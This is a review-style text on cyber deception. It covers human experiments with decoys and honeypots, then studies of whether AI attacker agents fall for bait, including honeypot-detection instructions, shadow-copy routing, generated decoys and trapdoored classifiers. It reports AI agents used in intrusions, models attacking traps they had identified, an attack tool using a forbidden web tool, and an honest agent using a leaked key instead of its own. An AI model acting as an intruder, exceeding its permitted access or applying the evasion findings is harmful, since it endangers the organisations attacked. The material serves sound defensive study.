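Besides using decoys, defenders can mislead an intruder on a network with host-based deception, in which software on a machine intercepts the intruder's commands and alters the results. *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 59 employees of a technical company, who thought they were evaluating a training course on hacking. Each had to copy a program to another machine on the network, run it there and bring back the output.

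For 29 of the participants, a tool called Moonraker interfered at almost every step. It added two decoys to the list of machines and falsely reported successful connections to them. On the real machines, it swapped the copied program for a different one with the same name, scheduled it to run five minutes late and corrupted the output when the participant copied it back. Both groups saw four target machines, so this study avoids Tularosa's problem of showing the groups different numbers of machines.

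Significantly fewer participants finished the task in the deceived group than in the control group, where 63% did. Those who finished took an average of 106 minutes with deception and 76 without, even after the researchers subtracted the built-in delay. Another seven deceived participants sent back a file without completing the remaining steps, and may have believed they had succeeded. Only 41% of the deceived group said afterwards, when asked, that they had suspected deception. One said they couldn't tell whether the problem was themselves or the network, and the pilot team had similarly blamed their own typing.

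The deceived participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines. Placement explains part of this, because 97% of all participants began with the first or last machine in the list, and those were the decoys. A defender can exploit this habit without making the decoys more realistic.

These participants were much less skilled than Tularosa's, and 73% had no red-team experience. The researchers also banned or disabled several common commands that Moonraker couldn't intercept, which a real intruder could have used. Outside the laboratory, corrupting the results of ordinary commands could also mislead honest administrators who type them.

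### Which bait people take

Building a network for each experiment is slow and expensive. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire instead, which also made it easy for researchers to repeat the test on language models. The study showed 47 people, mostly security professionals, the kind of text an attacker sees while exploring a system, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants, who knew that some of the material was deceptive, marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps.

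Across 3,669 answers, people marked a trap for attack in 37% of the answers where there was one, and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They also marked something to attack in 44% of answers about harmless material. People faced no penalty for marking a line, so these figures probably overstate how often a careful intruder would attack a trap.

To test whether traps protect real weaknesses, the researchers showed people the same vulnerable text with and without a trap. Participants marked the real weakness 87 times in 216 answers without the trap and 68 times with it, a fall of 22%. The fall was significant for the five traps combined, but individually only for a fake developer token and a fake address for an internal service. Both appeared in web server replies next to an outdated version number, which was the real weakness.

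Obvious bait worked less well. About half the answers recognised a file called "passwords.txt" as a trap, although nearly as many marked it for attack. Names containing "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion. There is some evidence that these preferences carry over to real attacks, because three file names that an earlier study had planted on public file-hosting services ranked in the same order of popularity in both studies. But a questionnaire can't show whether someone who overlooks a weakness at a glance would still miss it after an hour on the machine.

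### Designing decoys around attackers' biases

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) reports that the Tularosa study helped to motivate a larger American programme, ReSCIND. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the 45-month programme in 2023 to exploit predictable errors in attackers' reasoning, according to its *ReSCIND* page. The programme has run more than 20 studies with human participants.

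Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, tested 61 people on a simulated business network over two days. They planted "triggers", each meant to provoke a particular bias. One was a note, apparently left by an earlier attacker, with login details that offered a quick but risky way forward. It was meant to exploit loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In the main comparison, participants with triggers aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the only route to the deepest targets, compared with 67.8% for participants without them. Triggers also reduced progress, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. Not every trigger worked. Fake administrator accounts, for example, did not measurably change how people used such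 accounts.

The researchers ran the control sessions in late 2024 and the trigger sessions a few months later, so the sessions may have differed in more than the triggers. A more serious limitation is that the control network had no planted material, so the experiment can't show that bait designed around a bias works better than other plausible bait.

*Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on base-rate neglect, the same fallacy that misleads defenders about alarms. In it, 33 skilled attackers each completed one session with extra bait and one without. Both sessions included a server running up-to-date software and another running an old, vulnerable program that almost nobody would install on a modern Windows machine. An attacker who considered how unlikely this was should have suspected a lure. For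 the session with extra bait, the researchers added about 20 files to the suspicious server that resembled the data the attackers were after.

With the added files, the median number of interactions with the lure rose from 40 to 104, which would give a defender more chances to notice the intruder. However, the attackers stole just as much of the real data, and a questionnaire measuring each person's susceptibility to the bias did not predict how much the bait affected them. A simpler explanation is that people spent longer on the server because it contained more interesting files, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the files may have contributed.

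### What hired testers can't show

A paid tester has little to lose by touching a decoy, so their cost C in the deterrence model is close to zero. They also can't abandon the job for an easier target. These experiments therefore can't test whether decoys deter criminals. It is also unclear whether criminals or foreign intelligence officers would react as American professionals did.

The sessions were also short. More than half of Tularosa's participants said their usual jobs lasted a week or more, and Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit probably made them more aggressive and less careful. A patient intruder might set off fewer alarms or learn to recognise the decoys. But the Tularosa network had no defenders to respond to alerts. A defender could disconnect an intruder after the first alert, so the study may understate how much decoys can help a well-staffed security team.

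All these experiments used ordinary networks and files, not machine-learning systems. They are most relevant to the parts of the imaginary AI company that an intruder would explore in the same way, such as its servers, access keys and stored weights. They provide little evidence about customers who copy or jailbreak the model without breaking in.

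## Experiments on whether AI attackers take bait

An AI attacker is a language model with tools that carries out an intrusion with little or no human direction. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was Chinese state-backed, using its coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They expect such attackers to work faster than people, pursue far more targets at once and cost less to run. They note that a conventional worm follows the same script on every machine, so one patch or signature can stop all of it, whereas an AI attacker can change its approach at each step.

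Designers made decoys to fool people, so some of what worked in the human experiments, such as intruders blaming their own typing, might not work on a language model.

### The human questionnaire, given to 21 models

Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, repeated the Honeyquest questionnaire with language models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). The company summarises the results in a white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*. The researchers asked 21 models from ten providers to mark lines to attack and suspected traps in 174 pieces of text, the same task that Kahlhofer and colleagues had given people. The models gave 10,962 answers, or three per model for each piece of text.

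| Share of answers that marked it for attack | 47 people | 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Traps, all kinds | 37% | 78.5% |
| Traps in file listings | 42% | 82% |
| Traps in web server settings | 54% | 87% |
| Traps in web server replies | 36% | 84% |
| Traps in web requests | 30% | 70% |
| Real weaknesses | 44% | 77.6% |

All 21 models took the bait more often than people did, who took it 37% of the time on average. The models' rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, three of them versions of Claude. The white paper claims that every model did worse than "the best human attackers", but the 37% is for the whole human group, which included 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products, and 12 players of hacking competitions.

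The models also found far more of the real weaknesses than people did, so incompetence does not explain why they took the bait. They may have marked more lines. An answer counts as falling for a trap if any of its marks lands on one, so a respondent who marks many lines will score highly on both traps and real weaknesses. The models attacked the two at almost the same rate, whereas people attacked real weaknesses significantly more often than traps. People also often marked something in harmless text. Knowing how often the models did so would help test this explanation, but the white paper does not report it.

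Why a model takes the bait hardly matters for an alarm, because an attacker that tries everything will soon try a honeytoken. It matters more to a defender who hopes a decoy will draw attacks away from something real. Traps had drawn people away from real weaknesses nearby, but they had no significant effect of this kind on the models. The white paper explains this by saying that an AI agent works in parallel and takes both the bait and the real target, but nothing in the experiment ran in parallel. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt in one turn, without tools or memory. Marking one line did not use up anything the model needed to mark another. An agent with a limited budget, working on a real network, might be easier to distract.

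The white paper also advises defenders to make their bait obvious. It reports that models attacked conspicuous fake passwords and keys 83 to 100% of the time, while people recognised the same bait 46 to 66% of the time. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because a person can recognise a trap and still attack it. Obvious bait would also be a poor choice against a human intruder. Defenders rarely know in advance whether an attacker will be a human or an AI, but they can avoid guessing by planting both obvious and subtle decoys.

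### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

One model wrote that a file called "passwords.txt" was an obvious honeypot because real users never give files such conspicuous names, but then marked it for attack. This was typical of the models, which attacked 73% of the traps they identified in their reasoning and avoided only 20%.

Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of cases and attacked 73% of traps, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%. Across the 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

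That correlation compares models with each other, so it can't show that suspicion made no difference to what any one model did. The overall figures suggest that it made a small difference. Models attacked 78.5% of all traps but only 73% of those they had recognised, so they must have attacked the unrecognised ones more often. If they had recognised half the traps, for example, they would have attacked about 84% of the rest.

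Some of the white paper's examples are also weaker than they look. In one, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as bait, then attacked a third without recognising that it was also a trap, so it wasn't ignoring its own warning. If the 73% includes answers like this, it overstates the gap between recognition and action. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed a very old version number in a web server's reply and decided it might be bait but was "worth probing". The original questionnaire used that same version number as a real weakness, so the model may have been right.

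The white paper concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting bait. But in two model families, newer versions took bait less often. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. It rose between Kimi versions, so this is only weak evidence against the paper's conclusion. Tracebit, which sells decoys, also reports in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) that more capable models are harder to deceive.

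Horizon3.ai also sells security products, and it wrote the white paper for the executives who buy them. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but a questionnaire is weak evidence for the paper's advice to plant obvious bait "everywhere". The models didn't have to break into anything, and no alarm went off when one marked a trap.

### Telling the attacker what to look for

The models in that study had to work out for themselves what a trap looks like, but real attackers can give their agents published research on how to recognise honeypots. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested the effect of giving agents this research.

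The three researchers from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) built two versions of an automated attacker and ran them on an isolated network. Both used the same three openly available models, the same tools and the same sequence of steps. The researchers also gave one version an explanation of the known signs of three common free honeypots and a rule for classifying what it found. Each version faced 1,008 fake services over 12 rounds of 11 network layouts.

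The uninstructed version correctly identified 19% of the honeypots and the instructed one 97%. The instructed version also raised fewer false alarms, mistaking the network's one type of real service, a remote login, for a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases (0.7%), compared with 7 of 142 for the uninstructed version. The telltale signs appeared in nearly all the evidence that both versions collected, so the uninstructed version missed most honeypots despite having the information needed to identify them.

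The jump from 19% to 97% probably exaggerates how much the instructions improved the models' ability to tell fake from real. Six-sevenths of the fake services imitated industrial equipment, and the network contained no real industrial equipment, so an attacker that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on those. The remote logins are a fairer test because some were real and some fake. On those, correct identification still rose from 68% to 98%, and false alarms fell.

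The instructions covered honeypots that anyone can download and study. A company that builds its own decoys, or changes the standard ones enough to remove the known signs, would avoid this problem until someone learned to recognise the new ones. In the human pilot study, the red team with the decoy product's manual similarly learned to avoid its alarm. But a human team has to study the manual, while an AI attacker's operator can easily add the same knowledge to every agent's instructions. Public honeypots are therefore likely to become less effective against AI attackers sooner than against people.

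The models were also fairly small, and none had special training for attacks. Cordeiro and colleagues make no claim about the commercial models that Horizon3.ai tested. Those models might need less instruction, or their training data might already include descriptions of common honeypots.

### Do the two results conflict?

Prinos and colleagues found that AI attackers fall for obvious traps, while the DTU study found that they can identify almost every honeypot. These findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Prinos and colleagues measured what a model does once it suspects a trap. In the DTU study, a model identified 97% of honeypots after learning what to look for. An attacker could identify nearly every decoy and still touch most of them.

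The DTU researchers also asked their models what they would do next, and the answers suggest more caution than the questionnaire did. After being told that honeypots were present, the uninstructed version still chose to attack 27% of the targets it had identified as honeypots, and the instructed version 21%, both far below 73%. The warning also led the instructed version to abandon 40% of its planned attacks and the uninstructed version 23%, although some of the abandoned targets were real.

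Several differences could explain the lower figures. The DTU models had examined working services instead of a few lines of text, they were different models, and the question reminded them about honeypots just before they chose. The reminder is a plausible cause, because warning agents about deception also made the worst outcomes significantly less likely in Tracebit's live tests (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*). As Cox notes, defenders don't write the attacker's prompt. They would have to put the warning where the agent will read it, and the agent would have to believe it.

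Defenders therefore can't rely on AI attackers always taking the bait, but even an informed attacker may sometimes take it. The instructed agent in the DTU study identified nearly all the honeypots but still attacked 21% of them. On a network with many decoys, that rate would trigger many alarms. However, an intruder needs only one safe route, and an agent that avoids four out of five decoys is more likely to find one.

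### Why a suspected trap can be worth testing

In the deterrence model, an attacker gains on average from attacking a suspected decoy as long as it puts the chance that the target is fake below V/(V + C), where V is the gain from a real target and C the loss from touching a decoy. The questionnaire had no penalty for marking a trap, so C was zero and the limit was 1. It therefore made sense to mark any line that had any chance of being a real weakness. On that reading, a model that wrote "this is a honeypot" and marked the line anyway made no mistake, unless it was completely certain that the line was a trap.

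People faced no penalty either, yet they marked far fewer traps. They may have brought caution from their work, where touching a trap does have consequences. They may also have marked fewer because of the effort involved, as answering all 174 questions took them 45 to 60 minutes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that possible penalties affected the models' answers at all. The models may simply have reported anything that looked like a weakness, as people often ask them to do in security work.

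On a real network C is above zero, but for an AI attacker it can be very small. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an agent that solved every one of a set of hacking challenges for less than $20 in total. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, found that entering a honeypot cost their AI attacker an average of $0.50 in model fees if it never gave up, and $0.04 if it checked the machine after getting in and left when it looked fake. If C is $0.50, an attacker who is 90% sure that a machine is fake still gains on average by trying it if a real one would be worth more than $4.50. If C is $0.04, a real one need only be worth more than about $0.36.

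An attacker with a fixed budget also has to choose which machines to spend it on. Xie and colleagues gave their attacker between $1 and $5 to spend on a network of 12 real machines and 8 honeypots. Their method rejects the most suspicious machines before entry, ranks the rest partly by how genuine they look, and abandons any that seem fake once the attacker is inside. With $5, the attacker got into an average of 3.7 real machines using this method, compared with 3.0 when it divided the money equally and 2.3 when it chose at random. With $1 there was no difference. These averages come from only three runs each, but they suggest that a sensible attacker leaves suspected decoys until later instead of ruling them out. The decoys would then raise the alarm late, perhaps after the attacker had reached a real machine.

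These costs leave out what the defender does after the alarm. If touching a decoy means losing a stolen login that cost $500 to obtain, an attacker who is 90% sure that a target is a decoy needs it to be worth more than $4,500 if real. Tracebit reports that OpenAI made a similar point at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. OpenAI recommended honeytokens because an agent that finds a password can't tell whether using it will give it access or trigger an investigation, and the uncertainty slows it down. That uncertainty is a reason for caution only if the agent, or whoever runs it, has something to lose from being caught. If the defender takes hours to respond to a honeytoken alert, an attacker that costs little to run has little reason to hold back.

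## Experiments that measure harm to the real target

A decoy can raise an alarm while an attacker takes the real data by another route, so researchers have to record what happens to the real target to find out whether decoys prevent harm. They also need runs in which the defender fixes the weakness instead, to test whether decoys are more useful than hardening. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) includes both the record of the real target and the hardening runs.

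### A fix with and without bait

The target was a made-up records service with a forgotten debugging page that displayed a real access key. Anyone with the key could download the records. The attacker was a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Ghifiardi told it where to find the debugging page and the download address, and let it send up to eight requests in each of 60 sessions. The three groups of sessions differed in what the debugging page returned.

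| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker took the records | Sessions in which the service cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a honeytoken | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the third group, the page showed a fake key, and the service imposed a 15-minute block on any client that used it. In the one session without a block, the attacker read the page but then tried a key the service didn't recognise.

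Removing the leak fixed the service's only weakness and prevented every theft, so the honeytoken had none left to prevent. A real service probably has other weaknesses that nobody has found, and cutting the attacker off might also stop it from finding the next one. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether deception prevents more thefts when a fix is incomplete. Deception did improve detection, because the honeytoken identified an attacker in 95% of sessions and the fix alone never did.

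The study takes its title from an earlier, exploratory run in which the real leak stayed open and the decoys were elsewhere on the service. The decoys included a backup file containing a honeytoken and a disused internal interface, which in one version led to an endless series of pages. A model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked each version once. Both times it ignored the decoys, read the real key and took the records in six requests. In a third session, with no decoys, the same model found the key but never worked out the right download address. Single sessions can't show that decoys made any difference, but these show that an attacker with a working route may have no reason to explore.

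Ghifiardi responded by putting the bait where the leak had been, which made the bait hard to avoid. A defender can only do this after finding the leak, and could then just remove the leak instead.

All of these results come from one synthetic service and two small models running on local computers. A more capable model might have recognised the fake key or looked for another way in.

### When an honest client takes the bait

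Ghifiardi also let groups of AI agents attack the service while another agent used it legitimately. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. In one run it opened the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead of its own and lost access. In a later run with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it.

Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they cast doubt on the assumption that honest users have no reason to touch a honeytoken. In the earlier example, five of the six alerts from a fake key were real. If 1,000 customers connected through AI agents that look around before starting work, and 2% of those agents tried the key, there would be 20 more false alarms and the share of real alerts would fall to 19%.

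Moving the bait to where honest agents are less likely to find it would help, but attackers might then miss it too. Ghifiardi instead recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with something narrow and easy to reverse, like the 15-minute block. In one run, three attacking agents lost their access between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving the bait, while the other agents kept theirs. Such a narrow block protects honest clients, but an attacker running several agents loses only the ones that used the bait.

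### Moving the attacker to a shadow copy

A defender can't replace an undiscovered leak with bait. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for this situation in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*.

Before any attack, an AI agent reads a web application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to try. It isn't told about any known vulnerability. A second agent uses the list to plan lures: decoy pages, fake addresses, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens. Automatic checks reject any decoy page whose address already exists on the real application. Planning typically costs $2 to $2.40 per application.

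When the application goes live, a program called a router sits in front of it and tracks each client. A client becomes a suspect if it sends something that resembles a known type of attack or requests many pages that don't exist. It becomes a confirmed attacker if it uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy or sends an attack to one of the places on the list. From then on, the router sends all the client's new requests to a shadow copy with its own storage and a fake secret, so if the attacker later finds an exploit that works, it breaks into the copy.

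The researchers tested this on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications, and on 20 new tasks they built in the same format. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. In these tests, ARTEX ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with the defence | Exploit worked on the shadow copy only |
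|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The researchers designed the lures from observations of Opus 4.8 on the same 40 tasks, so the fairest test is ARTEX on the new tasks. On CVE-Bench, ARTEX compromised the real target in none of its 31 valid runs. Two applications failed to start, and the researchers discarded seven runs in which ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool, although it didn't compromise the real target in those either. A true compromise rate of up to about 11% would still be consistent with zero compromises in 31 runs.

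Opus 4.8 got through once, instead of five times, against a version of the defence with stricter router rules and an AI model that added new lures during the attack. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

### Why it matters that exploits worked on the copy

The zeros could mean either that the lures distracted ARTEX from finding a working exploit or that it found one and used it on the shadow copy. Roh and colleagues ran the same automatic grader on both the real target and the copy. Of the 15 new tasks that ARTEX solved without the defence, it also solved 12 on the copy. On CVE-Bench, it solved 10 of the 15 tasks on the copy for which a comparison was possible. The defence therefore redirected most of the exploits to the copy instead of stopping them. It may also have stopped a few, but one run per task is too few to tell.

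This means the attacker could still break in, and the protection depended on the router moving it in time. On CVE-Bench, the router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after six requests and 27 seconds. In 2 of the 31 valid runs, attack traffic reached the real application before then but failed. In one of the five Opus 4.8 compromises, the attacker received the real secret before the router had confirmed it as an attacker.

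The planning agent often failed to predict where ARTEX would attack. Only 22 of its 39 plans on CVE-Bench listed the vulnerable part of the application. The router still caught ARTEX after these misses because ARTEX tried many other things first. In one run, it sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent address before opening a decoy. An attacker that went straight to an unlisted weakness could get in without touching a lure, much as Ghifiardi's agent went straight to the leaked key.

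An attacker could also escape by changing its identity. In the experiment, the attacker had its own entry point to the application, so the router could always identify the attacker's requests. A real service would have to identify clients by network address or login session, and an attacker that changed these would start again as a new client.

It is also unclear how much of the protection came from deception. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic defence, a lure confirmed the attacker in 23. In the other 28, ARTEX sent an attack to a place on the list, which a filter could have detected without decoys. Once the router had confirmed an attacker, it could also have refused further requests. The experiment didn't include that option, so it can't show that a shadow copy protects better than blocking.

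A blocked attacker knows to try again from elsewhere, while a deceived one may stop because it believes it has succeeded. ARTEX's reports give some support for this possible advantage of deception. Across both versions of the defence, it reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including 20 without any working exploit. In five of those 30 reports it also called some other item a decoy, which resembles the gap between recognising and avoiding traps in the questionnaire study. But Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so stronger attackers may be harder to mislead this way.

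To check for false alarms, the researchers had a program follow links through the application like an ordinary visitor. The router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs. This was a mild test because the program didn't log in, search or use the application's programming interface. Ghifiardi's honest agent would have fared worse, because a single use of a honeytoken would have left it on the fake site with no way back. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release a client.

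### A decoy that grows as the attacker explores

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker return to the real target at any time and try to make the decoy more interesting. Signposts in the application's web pages and public files lead to a simulated maintenance machine that requires no password. Most of the simulation doesn't exist until the attacker looks at it. When the attacker opens a new file, a small language model generates contents, such as the address of an internal database and an account for it, that fit what the attacker has already seen. A separate program records each generated fact and uses the record to answer later commands, so the database will still be there when the attacker looks for it.

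The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step a larger model proposed three decoys, and the simulation generated four possible reactions to each. The researchers kept the decoy that most often led the simulated attacker to continue exploring, which gave them 24,807 examples.

The researchers tested AgentSnare on 15 CVE-Bench applications with four attacking models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each model had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 actions per attempt, and an application counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded. Without a defence, the attackers exploited 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. They compared AgentSnare with Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with scripted responses, and HoneyLLMd, which generates its responses with a language model. All three used the same signposts, so the comparison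 is mainly about what happens after the attacker enters.

| Measure | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: share of all the attacker's actions spent on the decoy | 15.6% | 28.4% | 49.9% |
| Divert: share of actions spent on the decoy after first entering it | 19.9% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Defuse: share of the attacker's claims of success based on evidence from the decoy | 28.9% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
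| Real targets exploited | 19 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

A delay of 49.9% means that about half of the attackers' actions went outside the decoy, and some of those reached the real application, which was still vulnerable. With AgentSnare in place, an attacker allowed 400 actions might spend about 200 of them outside the decoy, as many as an attacker had in total when there was no defence. The researchers didn't test larger budgets, so AgentSnare may only have postponed some of the compromises it seems to have prevented. This matters for AI attackers because they can take extra actions with so little effort.

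Judging by the defuse figure, an operator who trusted the agent's reports would mostly receive worthless results, but one who checked them could send the agent back to try again.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker that expected decoys. They used Rouxii, the instructed attacker from the Danish study, with GPT-5.4 as its model. Rouxii exploited three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, one with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare. It based a smaller share of its claims on decoy evidence than the ordinary GPT-5.4 attacker did (77.6% compared with 96.5%), but spent a slightly larger share of its actions on the decoy (39.6% compared with 37.7%).

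A fall from three exploited applications to none could be due to chance (p = 0.25 on an exact paired test). Rouxii's instructions were also about public honeypots, not AgentSnare. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, would be a harder test. The signposts led to the same maintenance address in every run, so an operator who had read the paper could tell the agent to ignore that address. A defender could respond by changing the address and the wording around it.

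### Traps that stay the same

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted misleading text in advance and left it unchanged during the attack. It included fake credentials, invented weaknesses and false claims that a machine had no vulnerabilities. They put ten such items on each of 11 practice machines and attacked them with PentestGPT, an AI hacking tool, running on GPT-4o. Without the planted text, the attacker exploited the first way in on seven of the machines in at least one of three attempts. With the text in place, it didn't find the way in on any machine. The paper describes this as protecting all 11 machines, but the attacker had failed to exploit the first way in on four of them even without the planted text.

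They also tested several ways of preparing the attacker, using single pieces of text instead of complete attacks. An unprepared attacker fell for 84% of the traps. When its instructions described the tricks, it fell for only 1%, but it also rejected 94% of the harmless text, a false-alarm rate that would leave it with little to act on. A combination of several detectors worked better. With it, the attacker fell for 14% of the traps and rejected 25% of the harmless text. Even then, an attacker that met ten traps would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one, assuming the risks were independent.

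These traps may not work on newer models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues adapted 13 similar items for their web applications, and the four attackers exploited 29 of 60 targets, the same number as with no defence. Eight of the items produced no visible response, and the other five each used up one or two of the attacker's actions. An attacker that can test a false clue that quickly loses almost nothing by following it. This wasn't an exact replication, because the items were in different places and the researchers were testing them as a rival to their own approach.

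Weak attackers can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90% of its commands on decoys and stole no data in any of the ten trials with each of three deception strategies. But it succeeded in only two of ten trials without decoys, so there was little harm to prevent.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a honeypot address next to a real, vulnerable one and used an AI model to adapt the honeypot's replies to the attacker's behaviour. Eight attack tools each made three attempts on each of two models. They reached the real data in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and 38 of 48 with AgentTrap. Two tools, CAI and PentestAgent, accounted for six of the eight fewer successes. Claude Code reached the data every time, on both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. As a counterattack, the honeypot also sent the agent a request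 for its operator's access key, and obtained it in nine runs.

AgentTrap and AgentSnare both change their decoys during an attack and leave the real weakness open, yet their results are very different. The difficulty of the real targets may explain part of the difference. AgentTrap's attackers succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, while AgentSnare's exploited only 48% of their targets even with three attempts at each. An attacker that quickly finds a way in spends little time on decoys, as in Ghifiardi's exploratory run. Another possible explanation is that AgentSnare offers a whole machine to explore instead of a single address. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

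### What each comparison can show

The studies used different tasks and attackers, so their success rates don't rank the defences. Their designs also answer different questions.

| Study | Was the real weakness reachable? | Was there a comparison with fixing or blocking? | Did the attacker expect decoys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi, main experiment | No, the bait replaced it | Yes, with fixing | No |
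| Roh and colleagues | Only until the router confirmed the attacker | No | Its instructions told it to distrust convenient shortcuts |
| *AgentSnare* | Yes | No | In one additional test |
| *AgentTrap* | Yes | No | No general warning, though one tool told its model to check replies for malicious content |
| *Cloak, Honey, Trap* | Yes | No | In tests on single pieces of text, not complete attacks |

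Only Ghifiardi compared deception with hardening, and in that study all the prevention came from hardening. The other studies compared deception with doing nothing, which is the relevant comparison only if the defender has no fix and can't block the attacker.

Decoys also give a company more software to harden, and they can introduce weaknesses that comparisons of attack success leave out. Cordeiro and colleagues found that one malformed message could freeze Conpot, a honeypot that imitates industrial controllers. Its network ports still appeared open and its log showed nothing unusual, so an operator might not notice that it had stopped working. Ghifiardi found and fixed a fault in the lab's monitoring system that could have given access to other internal machines.

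### With a fix and without one

If a fix exists, the evidence favours applying it first and using deception to find out who is still trying to get in. Deception can also help against an attacker that no fix would stop, such as one holding a valid key. In a test on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi gave an attacking client a working key and had it log in to a honeypot. The service began refusing the key within about 0.3 seconds of the login attempt, while an honest client completed all 100 of its requests. The honeypot login was scripted, so the test shows how fast a defence can act on an alarm but not how often a real attacker would set one off.

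Deception can prevent harm as well as detect it when no fix exists yet. Roh and colleagues provide the best evidence, because their defence withstood an attack tool in real use, on vulnerabilities the defence wasn't designed around. Their approach also improves on a decoy that the attacker can leave, because a confirmed attacker needs a new identity to return to the real target. But blocking confirmed attackers doesn't require a fix either, so a company deciding whether to pay for a shadow copy would need to know how much protection the copy adds beyond blocking.

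Decoys might also delay the discovery of a weakness. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) proposes planting fake vulnerabilities in a program's source code. Each looks like a route to a dangerous operation, but the program can never follow it. Confirming a weakness takes an AI agent much more effort than suspecting one, so every convincing fake uses up part of its budget. This works only if the attacker's budget is limited, and the real weakness stays in the code until someone repairs it.

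## Tests of traps built into models against adversarial examples

In the experiments so far, the decoys were placed beside the real target, so an attacker who could reach the target directly could ignore them. A trapdoor is built into the model itself, where anyone looking for adversarial examples will already be searching.

### How an attacker's search can be lured

Suppose an attacker has a copy of an image classifier and wants it to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The attacker calculates a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model moves towards the label the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each pixel would affect it. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the model gives the wrong label. Changing pixels at random would take far too long. To keep the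 total change hard to notice, the attacker limits it, commonly by letting each colour value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

This search always heads downhill from where it starts, so it tends to find a nearby low point, which may not be the lowest. A defender can therefore train a wide, deep dip into the model that draws in most searches. The defender deceives the person running the search program, who mistakes the resulting image for an ordinary adversarial example and submits it. No one is deceived during the search itself, because the program has no beliefs.

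### Training a trapdoor into a model

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, turned this idea into a working defence. DARPA's GARD programme, which focused mainly on hardening, helped to fund the work.

The defender first picks a label to protect, such as "speed limit", and a secret pattern. In the simplest tests, the pattern was a square of random colours, 6 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of the image. The defender blends the pattern into the image at 10% strength, so where the image value is 200 and the pattern value is 50, the result is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185.

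The defender then trains the model on ordinary images with their true labels and on images containing the pattern, all labelled "speed limit". Training looks for the weights that minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ))

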